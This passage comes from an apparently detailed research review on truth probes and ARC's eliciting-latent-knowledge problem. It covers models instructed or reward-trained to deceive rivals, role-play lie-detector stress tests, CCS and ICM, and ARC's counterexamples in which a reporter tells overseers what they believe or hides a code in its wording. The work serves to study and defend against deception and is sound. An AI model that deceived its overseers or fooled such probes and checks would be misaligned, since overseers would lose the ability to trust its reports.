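Training on both kinds of trial works because it includes cases where the truth and the prescribed answer differ. This training needs correct labels for the rival trials, where the model's output is false. The overseer in the vault has no such labels for hidden tampering, and Jayabahu acknowledges that someone monitoring a model not yet caught deceiving may lack them too. The repaired probe also had about twice as many training examples, and no comparison used equal numbers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra examples.

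Another reason not to treat the 1.000 as a recovered belief is that the prompt states the secret, so the probe may be finding a copy of the input that the model has carried forward. In the reward-trained model, the probe could read the bit perfectly by the fourth of 42 layers. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In a model instructed to deceive, the probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it was no longer reading a value copied from the prompt. But none of the models in this version deceived rivals reliably, and three attempts to train one to do so by reward failed.

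Whether the models use the information that the probes detect is only partly settled. A model must rely on the right bit to consistently give rivals the wrong one, so the game resembles Bob's sums. However, pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the repaired probe's direction changed at most 2 of 1,000 answers from false to true. In one instructed model, the unrepaired probe's direction influenced the answers more than the repaired one's, although the unrepaired probe was less accurate about the truth. A probe can evidently detect a fact very accurately without identifying the part of the computation that acts on it.

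### Probes on models that play a character

A model that plays a flat-earther has to contradict something it would otherwise state correctly. This makes role-play closer to an ordinary false belief than Bob's rules or a secret bit, neither of which resembles one.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters, among them a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers count an answer as true if it agrees with what the model consistently says as an assistant, and they kept only questions on which the assistant was right. They tested eight earlier probes and one of their own.

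In the simplest test, the true answers come from the assistant and the false ones from the character. Most of the earlier probes did reasonably well, but the system prompt alone is enough to separate true answers from false ones, because only the false ones follow a description of a character. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the character's description, and several probes then did much worse.

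They also built tests that each separate the truth from one other thing a probe might be reading. In one, the system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so. In another, the model must answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

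| What the probe trained on | Answers in their own context | Both answers after the character's description | Truth against private belief | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
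| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The column on private belief comes closest to directly testing whether probes read what is true or what someone thinks. The results are mixed. Some probes ignored the character's belief completely, but one that the table omits, trained on plain factual statements outside any conversation, scored only 0.621, not far above chance. Results in the instructions column are much worse. Seven of the eight earlier probes ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets above the correct answer in the wrong ones. The eighth scored 0.956, but its readings were reversed on several other tests, so this score doesn't show that it is reliable. Much of what these probes detected as truth was apparently closer to whether the model was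 following instructions, which is equivalent to Jayabahu's prescribed answer.

The bottom row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, which they trained on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt orders the wrong answer but the label still records the truth. The same fix worked in the game of allies and rivals. The probe's perfect scores on the last two tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed its training data to remove those substitutes. Its score of 0.976 is more informative, because none of the 15 characters appeared in training.

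That result makes Jayabahu's problem less severe. An overseer may not need labels for the falsehoods that matter, and could instead train a probe by ordering a model to give wrong answers that anyone can check, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of the elements, and hoping the probe also works on the falsehoods that matter. Such data still can't separate the truth from what a well-informed person believes. A human simulator would also pass the role-play tests, because the researchers scored the probes against facts that people already know.

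Truth probes probably still track other substitutes for truth. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly when the researchers made the truth conflict with private belief, instructions or the likelihood of the answer. But it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's description.

### Speakers from the past

Historical characters allow a cleaner comparison, because people once held many beliefs now known to be false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made models speak as ten historical figures and five typical people of various periods. For each character, they wrote two groups of statements that are false today: claims the person would have accepted, such as that the ether transmits light, and claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected. A truth probe's scores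 should rise for the accepted claims if it tracks what the character would say, but stay low for both groups if it tracks what is true.

The researchers scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement was at 0 and the average true one at 1. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character, false statements that the person would have accepted rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that the person would have accepted and that are true now scored 0.86. The model's behaviour was consistent with these scores. When told that many experts disagree, it maintained only 14% of the period's false beliefs but 65% of the true ones, often while staying in character.

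Playing a character did have some effect on the scores of both groups of claims. For all 15 characters, the claims that the character would have accepted kept more of their original scores than the others did. The score of 0.43 also suggests that the probe rates a plausible old theory higher than an ordinary falsehood.

Sturgeon and colleagues then trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of a period accepted from ones they rejected. Because all the statements were false, this probe tested for belief with truth held constant. Its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction. Any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the result doesn't show a special arrangement inside the model. It does show that the truth probe was not just a probe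 for the period's opinions.

These results look more favourable than those of von Klinski and colleagues, but the two studies tested their probes differently. Sturgeon and colleagues presented statements in the user's message and measured how far the probe scores moved. Von Klinski and colleagues used the models' own answers and required each probe to rank true ones above false ones. Format probably also explains part of the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text worked on chat messages in Llama's deeper layers but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30.

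Heavier training moved the truth readings further. Open Character Training, a longer procedure that instils a character's outlook, raised the readings for accepted falsehoods by 0.12 on the same scale. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. It raised the readings for false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged. If a vault's AI went through training of this kind, a probe that had worked well on an earlier version might start to score the AI's false outputs as true.

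### A character's belief beside the facts

A human simulator must represent what a person believes separately from what is true. Experiments using stories have found such representations, and they can be surprisingly easy to access.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses a story in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the story with a statement about the pitcher and trained two kinds of linear probe on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. One kind was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and the other whether Noor would think it was true.

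Probes on many heads predicted the truth. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a small group in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy, and some heads carried both. The researchers also changed the activations along a direction for "the character believes it and it is false". The model's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions about false beliefs, but fell from 95% to 85% when the character's belief was true. So the model evidently used what the probes had found, or something closely connected to it. Later work extended this to more model families and, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found that representations of belief become more reliable in larger and instruction-tuned models.

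In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) traced the separation more closely with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is. The researchers copied a small part of the activations from one prompt into another and checked whether the second prompt's answer changed to match the first's. They located two mechanisms this way, in three families of models with about 7 billion parameters.

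One mechanism is a "slot", a set of directions that holds the color but not whose color it is. Changing its contents changed answers about reality as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. The other is a "router", which acts at the end of the question and determines whether the model gives the believed color or the real one. Replacing the router's activations with those from a donor prompt switched the model from one kind of answer to the other without transferring the donor prompt's color.

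If larger models handle beliefs in a similar way, they use much of the same computation for "what is so" and "what she thinks", with a small switch that selects between them depending on the question. A direct translator and a human simulator might then be about equally easy to build from the same parts, which would be a problem for truth probes. Steele and colleagues do not argue this, and their evidence comes from short templates about colors, where the text supplies everything the model needs.

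*Mechanist* (2026), in which an AI system carried out the research, identified a different part of the mechanism in the Pythia models, a set of attention heads that are especially important for tracking beliefs. Masking these heads impaired belief tracking, while masking random heads had little effect. The impairment grew during training as the models got better at tracking beliefs.

### Has anyone found the overseer's belief?

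No experiment appears to have found a truth probe that demonstrably tracks what its own overseer believes. Probes can read Noor's beliefs and separate the opinions of past centuries from the truth. But the text describes Noor's situation, and fine-tuning taught the quirky models what mistakes Bob makes. ARC's overseer supplies the labels, and the data may contain no other information about that person.

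The closest case is probably the version of the auditor stories in which Roger and colleagues' probe seemed to detect what the auditor would notice. But they inferred this from the probe's failures, and the auditor was a character in the stories who supplied no labels.

Mallen and colleagues describe an experiment that would come closer. The experimenter would train a model on feedback from people who make ordinary mistakes, with nothing in the prompt to show which labels are reliable, and then test whether a probe can detect the outputs that reproduce those mistakes. To test for a human simulator, the experimenter would have to train the probe on the same people's correct verdicts, then check whether it repeats their errors on questions that those people predictably get wrong. An AUROC near 0 on those questions would be the first direct observation of ARC's bad reporter, and a score near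 1 would show that training had avoided it in that case.

### Conditions met

Bob's arithmetic comes closest to ARC's problem. To imitate him, a model needs the true result or an equivalent calculation, so there is good reason to think that the use condition holds. There is no such reason for the inference set. The probes trained on Alice's prompts and applied to Bob's met the clean labels condition because they used no labels from Bob's prompts, although results on those prompts helped to suggest the rule for choosing a layer. The tie condition holds for a stand-in for the labeller's answers. "What the named speaker would say" fits Alice's labels perfectly, but the speaker does not supply those labels, and a change of name marks where the answers become false.

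The game of allies and rivals has the same strengths and the same stand-in if the probe trains only on allies. The repair that gives 1.000 breaks the clean labels condition. The role-play and historical studies use more natural falsehoods, but it is doubtful that the model uses the facts a character's opinions contradict, since it can repeat the opinions without relying on those facts. In the stories, the researchers gave the probes each character's beliefs as labels, which removes the tie between truth and belief. None of the experiments involves facts unknown to people, but this case does not require them. The experiments are partial counterparts of the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator, because none of them tests whether a probe learns the truth or the beliefs of the person who labelled its data.

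## Do simplicity, early layers or consistency favour the honest reading?

If correct labels fit a direct translator and a human simulator equally well, the labels alone can't determine which one training produces. ARC considered training the reporter to minimise its error on the labelled questions plus a penalty for some feature of how it works, such as its size. Both reporters make the same errors, so training should produce the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues proposed five such penalties and found a counterexample to each, though they thought the penalties narrowed the range of situations in which training would produce the human simulator. Probe researchers have since tried similar approaches, mostly for other reasons.

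### A small reporter

A penalty on complexity should favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator only has to locate each human concept inside the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a complete model of how a person reasons. The advantage should be greatest for a reporter that answers only one kind of question, such as where the diamond is, because the translator then needs only a few concepts.

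ARC's counterexample is a very large predictor. The size of the human simulator depends only on the person, but the translator may grow with the predictor. If the simulator takes a million numbers to specify, simplicity favours a translator that needs ten thousand for a small predictor, but not one that needs ten million for a huge predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons in low-level physics and a question about how many people are in the room. The translation gets longer as the predictor's reasoning moves from rigid bodies down to molecules, atoms and fields. They call the example unrealistic, but they find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing networks.

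A penalty on computing time faces a similar problem. Simulating a person means working through their whole picture of the world to answer even one question, while the translator can look the answer up. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the lookup may also take a lot of computation. ARC thought this penalty had more promise because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, and the computation this saves may grow with the predictor. The saving only helps if the training questions are hard enough to slow the simulator down without being too hard for the translator. Encrypted messages, for example, could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone could build a suitable dataset.

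A linear probe, with only a few thousand parameters, is a loose, extreme version of both of ARC's penalties. Burns et al. and Mallen et al. use linear probes but don't present them as a test of those penalties, so the comparison is only an interpretation.

A probe this small cannot contain a model of a person, but it doesn't need one if the language model has already computed what the person believes. The experiments with stories found that a linear probe can read such beliefs from the language model's activations. A probe for the truth is then exactly as complex as a probe for the person's belief, so the complexity penalty doesn't favour either. ARC's argument for the penalty assumed that the simulator had to supply its own model of the person.

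Nobody appears to have tested the counterexample directly. That would require enlarging the predictor while keeping the overseer the same, and checking whether a size penalty eventually selects the overseer's beliefs. In the quirky models, probes recovered more of the truth from more capable base models, which is the opposite of the trend the counterexample predicts. But those questions used ordinary concepts, and the models were small.

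Another of ARC's penalties applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it would work with any predictor that produces one, while a translator depends on the details of one predictor. In the counterexample, the simulator avoids the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and answering nonsensically with any other. Linear probes cannot test this idea, because a direction for truth and a direction for belief would both lose their meaning in a separately trained network.

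### Early layers

The predictor computes the predicted video last. A reporter that relies on the video is suspicious, because a translator could have found the diamond in the earlier calculations that produced it. ARC's penalty on "downstream" variables therefore increases with all the computation needed to produce the activations a reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work.

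In the favourable case, a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips on camera. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the human simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the rip will show.

Christiano and colleagues compared this penalty to attaching a question-answering output to every layer of a network and preferring the earlier ones. Mallen and colleagues later used a similar rule, the Earliest Informative Layer, but justified it by experiment. Probes on middle layers carried over from Alice to Bob better than probes on later layers, and the first layers contained little information of any kind.

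To apply the rule, they train a probe on every layer and measure its AUROC on new questions of the same kind as the training questions. A layer l counts as informative if

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5),

where AUROC_max is the best score of any layer. They then take the earliest informative layer, or the middle layer if none qualifies. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. With scores of 0.70 at layer 8, 0.885 at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 16, the rule selects layer 12. Because it is applied to linear probes, it roughly combines the two charges in ARC's penalty.

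Older experiments on other models also favour probing the earlier part of a model. In 2022, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt, and the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of a probe on the model's encoder, the half that processes the question, went from 82.1% to 83.8%, while that of a probe on the decoder, which produces the answer, fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The errors in the added answers may not have caused the model's drop, since a series of correct answers had much the same effect on its behaviour.

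*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J. Adding "That's right!" after a statement made a label-free probe on the last layer much less accurate, while a probe eight layers earlier lost less accuracy. Roger's tentative explanation is that the last layer mainly keeps what helps predict the next word. This is consistent with Jayabahu's probe, which read the true bit in the middle layers and its opposite in later ones.

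These results suggest that language models often compute an answer first and adapt it to the speaker afterwards. ARC's counterexample reverses the order. A robber alters the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has forecast the tampering, it can already determine that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but it has not yet computed whether the robber will take it.

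A reporter under pressure to answer early can stop as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be in the room or that the owner will believe so. In the training scenes both facts lead to the same answer, so the shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy and sometimes saves computation. In a scene with a robber, the reporter answers "yes" before the model has computed whether the diamond is stolen.

The Earliest Informative Layer has the same weakness. If the overseer's belief became readable at layer 10 and the truth at layer 14, both would fit the trusted labels, and the rule would select layer 10. Mallen's inference questions are the closest case, because Bob's cue, a word such as "not", should be available before the model has compared the two sentences. But the cue often gives the wrong answer to Alice's questions, so training on her labels penalises a probe that relies on it. A proper test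 would need training questions on which the cue and the truth always agree and test questions on which they differ, and no experiment appears to have included both.

### Consistency without labels

ARC's last penalty compares a reporter's answers across scenes. Two scenes might have nearly identical actions and videos, with tampering visible to a person in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that scene, the inconsistency would reveal that it isn't answering honestly. People could also look for odd patterns in the answers as a whole.

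The closest method in probe research is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues developed to work without labels. They discuss ARC's problem as related work and describe their own problem as an empirical version of it, but they derive CCS from logic and do not connect it to this penalty. CCS also requires much less, since it only compares a statement with its negation.

CCS starts by writing each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". From the activations of every "Yes" version it subtracts the average over all the "Yes" versions, and it treats the "No" versions in the same way. This removes the effect of the word itself. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

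L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always gives 0.5 meets this condition, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises it. The table uses the question "Are cats mammals?" as an example.

| Probe | p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
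| Follows the truth | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Follows the opposite | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Always gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always gives 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

To get an answer, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The first probe gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which means yes. The second gives 0.15, which means no, although its loss is the same. Burns and colleagues chose between the two orientations by reporting whichever was more accurate on the test questions. They suggested that the logic of "and" could in principle identify the correct orientation without labels.

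ARC's counterexample to its own penalty is a reporter that plays the "look consistent game", giving whatever coherent set of answers will pass the checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a set always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They also think a reporter could sometimes find it without needing more effort as the predictor grows. They call this argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

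### Anything can be consistent

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave a simple proof that CCS has the corresponding problem. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, with value 1 or 0, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The property could be "the answer is yes", "the question has an even number of words" or "the overseer thinks the answer is yes". A human simulator can therefore achieve zero loss.

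A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, another probe exists that sorts them that way with the same loss, provided the loss is slightly corrected to treat both ends of the scale alike. The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent all these alternatives or that training will find them, which depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser.

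In the experiments, training did find some of them. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They compared CCS with two other methods that use no labels: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between the two versions of each question vary most, and k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters. All three methods had classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the 50 CCS runs, some of them perfectly. A probe trained on correct labels still worked, so the activations still contained information about whether the reviews were positive or negative.

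A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both versions of a question the same probability, and so have a high consistency loss. To keep the loss low, a probe has to combine the word with the answer, for instance by giving a high probability to "positive" when the word is "Banana" and to "negative" when it is "Shed".

In a more natural version, the prompt describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gives a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks very much like ARC's bad reporter, but Farquhar and colleagues point out another explanation. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer, and the probe may be detecting only whether the two words match. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was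 weaker and became equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

The third experiment removed the matching words. In the examples, Alice classified texts by topic correctly, except that she always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. The model then received a new text without her opinion. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although all the probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

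In the quirky models, CCS recovered 54% of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth on hard questions when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on a mix of Alice's and Bob's prompts. Bob's answers are as consistent as Alice's, so the loss does not favour hers once his prompts are in the training data.

These experiments show the counterexample in a simple form, since a consistent set of false opinions scored better than the truth on the loss that was meant to identify the truth. But Alice and Bob are characters in prompts, and nobody has applied ARC's stronger check, which compares a reporter's answers about pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the tampering is visible.

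### How many directions look true?

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features would look like truth, so that picking the right one would take little extra information. Roger's experiments are evidence against this. He first tested untrained probes with random weights, choosing the better of the two orientations for each. On some easy datasets these probes averaged 75% accuracy, so comparing CCS with 50% guessing makes it look better than it is. In the comments, one of the method's creators replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors by a factor of five.

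Roger then trained a series of CCS probes, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Evidently, many directions sort these questions well, and a small probe that satisfies the loss might use any of them. According to the reply, this is true, but the 20 probes might all classify statements in roughly the same way, in which case it would matter little which one an overseer used.

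The probes were also less consistent than you would expect from their training. Their loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.20, the loss a probe would get by assigning a probability of 0.4 to everything. They often rated both versions of a question as true or both as false, but still got the answer right because they gave the correct version a higher probability.

It may be that the consistency loss contributes little. In the original experiments, PCA was only about one percentage point less accurate than CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree more often than their accuracies would lead one to expect. Some algebra makes this less surprising. If x and y are a direction's scores for the two versions of a question, then

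(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy.

The right-hand side is large when both scores are far from zero and have opposite signs, which is roughly what "confident and consistent" means in CCS. PCA finds directions with large differences, so it favours much the same thing. Schouten and Bloem (2025) have since rewritten CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of problem that PCA solves. Their version performs about as well and has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting values. This makes CCS more reliable at finding a consistent direction, but it doesn't make that direction more likely to be the truth.

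### Coherence across a whole dataset

Later methods ask for more than agreement between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a complete set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to the model. The score of a set of labels is

U = αP − I.

Here P measures mutual predictability. The researchers hide each label in turn, measure the probability the model gives it based on all the others, and add up the logarithms. If the model gives three hidden labels a probability of 0.9 each, P = 3 ln 0.9 = −0.32. If its predictions are no better than chance, at 0.5 each, P = 3 ln 0.5 = −2.08, a worse score. The term I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true, and α sets the balance between P and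 I.

The search usually starts from eight random labels. It adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels from the search. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 models. The CCS figures use its best layer and orientation, which gives it an advantage.

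| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Rejecting common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The supplied labels are correct answers except in the third row, where they are single judgements by human annotators.

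Wen and colleagues accept Farquhar's point that many prominent features satisfy logical rules, and they offer mutual predictability as the remedy. Two results support their proposal. The misconception questions come from a test built around common false claims, so labels that followed popular opinion should have scored badly. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, and a model that had learned to imitate them would have done no better.

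However, a well-informed person's beliefs are also mutually predictable, and a model trained on human writing should be able to predict them easily. None of the four tasks would distinguish that person's beliefs from the truth. The method also depends on the right concept already being salient to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Logical consistency again mattered less than expected, and served mainly to prevent the search from giving every example the same label.

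*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that connects these methods to ARC's complexity penalty. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and shows that maximising it is the same as minimising their description length, with the pretrained model as the code. For example, a set of answers with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to describe, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Coherence is thus a preference for simplicity, as measured by the pretrained model's probabilities. ARC's objection therefore applies here too, because coherence will favour human beliefs over the truth if they are shorter to describe in this code.

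### Tests with something more prominent than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting, a method related to ICM that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous answers. Most of these tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In one, the model had to recognise correct solutions to maths problems, and the prompt said that a character agreed with a solution chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which suggests that the more prominent a feature is to the model, the more it lowers accuracy.

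Another test used political claims from a fact-checking site. The methods mostly found the political side when the prompt asked which side a claim favoured, but nearly all of them still sorted claims more by side than by accuracy when the prompt asked whether the claim was correct. Bootstrapped prompting failed here too, although it was the only method to follow the prompt reasonably well on a test about offensive comments. Mutual predictability may therefore help in some cases, but it doesn't solve the problem in general.

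Unequal numbers of true and false examples cause a separate problem. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true, so subtracting the average "Yes" activation removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had already reported that imbalance can stop CCS from finding the truth. Canavan and colleagues confirmed this for maths solutions that were all correct, but were surprised to find that CCS and PCA did as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were wrong.

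Their test with computer commands is closer to the vault, where most days pass without a theft. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 at separating malicious commands from safe ones. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the smaller one. Without correct labels for the real task, an overseer could not directly check how well such a probe worked, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could stay hidden until they caused serious harm.

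### Rewarding varied answers

The Alignment Research Center's contest in early 2022 produced further penalties and rewards, and *ELK prize results* groups them by the counterexample that defeats them. One family of entries rewards a reporter for giving varied answers. Suppose two scenes produce the same video, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. When asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator gives the same answer for both scenes, while the translator answers "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, so a reward for variety should favour the translator.

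The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. It works out which situations the person would consider possible, then picks one using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. If the person thinks there is a 30% chance that the diamond is gone, the reporter answers that it is gone in about 30% of such scenes, whether or not it really is.

Other entries reward the reporter only for information that a second AI can use, for instance to guess the predictor's activations. The reporter could then hide a code in its choice of words. Entrants proposed limiting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other, and these versions won prizes because they were harder to defeat. But a reporter might still encode its message in details that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

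Another prize-winning idea requires a reporter's answers to change gradually. Across a series of scenarios, a robber might raise a fake screen faster and faster, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator abruptly changes its answer at that point, though almost nothing about the theft has changed. The idea fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because a small change inside the model, such as inserting "not", can then represent a large change in the world.

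No probe experiment seems to have set up these counterexamples. ARC rejected an entry that proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agree, because agreement only helps if some of the reporters are already honest. Canavan and colleagues used a closely related method, combining 128 or 256 label-free probes and reversing any probe that disagreed with the rest on at least half of the examples. On the political claims, combinations of PCA directions were the only method that followed accuracy more than political side. They did not do reliably well elsewhere, and the researchers do not present them as a test of ARC's objection.

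### What the experiments contain

The use condition is largely untested here, because these experiments mostly measure only whether a method finds the right answers. The clean labels condition nearly holds for CCS, which uses true labels only to decide which side of its probe means "true", and it holds for ICM, which uses no true labels. The tie condition holds in a different form, because a character's consistent opinions can satisfy the losses as well as the truth does, but no experiment used the opinions of the overseer who supplied the labels.

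ARC devised its penalties mainly for ontology mismatch, which also requires the model's concepts to be new to people. The blog posts required a skill that the annotators lacked, but no experiment used a model with concepts foreign to people. The experiments are therefore only partial counterparts of ARC's cases. They reproduced a simple version of the consistency counterexample but did not test the growing translator or the patient robber.

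## Has knowledge that the overseer lacks been tested?

The transistor attack depends on physics that nobody understands, and experiments only approximate this ignorance, to varying degrees. In some experiments, researchers have the right answers but keep them out of training. In others, a model withholds facts that the person questioning it may not know. Facts that nobody knew when the model was trained are the hardest to test, because someone eventually has to score the answers.

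### From easy questions to hard ones

ARC's obvious plan was to train a reporter on questions people can check and hope that it also answers the rest correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used questions from school science, high school and college science exams, trivia that requires combining several facts, and maths word problems. They ranked difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and number of reasoning steps.

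The model learned from correct answers to easy questions and then took a test of hard ones. The researchers either put eight or ten solved questions in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 160 questions, or trained a linear probe on 160 questions to pick the right option from the model's activations. They measured success by the supervision gap recovered:

(E − U) / (H − U).

E, H and U are all accuracies on hard questions. E comes from training on easy questions, H from training on hard ones, and U from asking the untrained model. If U is 50%, H is 60% and E is 58%, training on easy questions recovers 80% of the gap between U and H.

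Llama usually recovered between 70% and 100%. On the widest jump, from third-grade science to college exams, it recovered 57%, compared with 74% when trained on eighth-grade questions. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the easy exam questions and 20% of the hard ones, a probe trained on the easy set did better on the hard test than one trained on the hard set.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy answers may lead the model to use an internal representation of truthfulness, which would work at any level of difficulty. But as with sandwiching and the quirky models' hard arithmetic, the scores are based on answers people already know, so they can't show whether a model is giving the truth or what a well-educated person would say. The researchers say their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can settle, such as open scientific problems. They also could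 not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

### From a weak supervisor to a strong student

The labels in that experiment were correct. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* is the harder case in which a capable model learns from a supervisor that makes mistakes. Collin Burns, who had led the work on CCS, studied it with a team at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human overseer:

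1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, which made it a fair but fallible judge of the task.
2. The small model labelled new questions, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

The score is the performance gap recovered, as for the quirky models. Here the floor is the supervisor's accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

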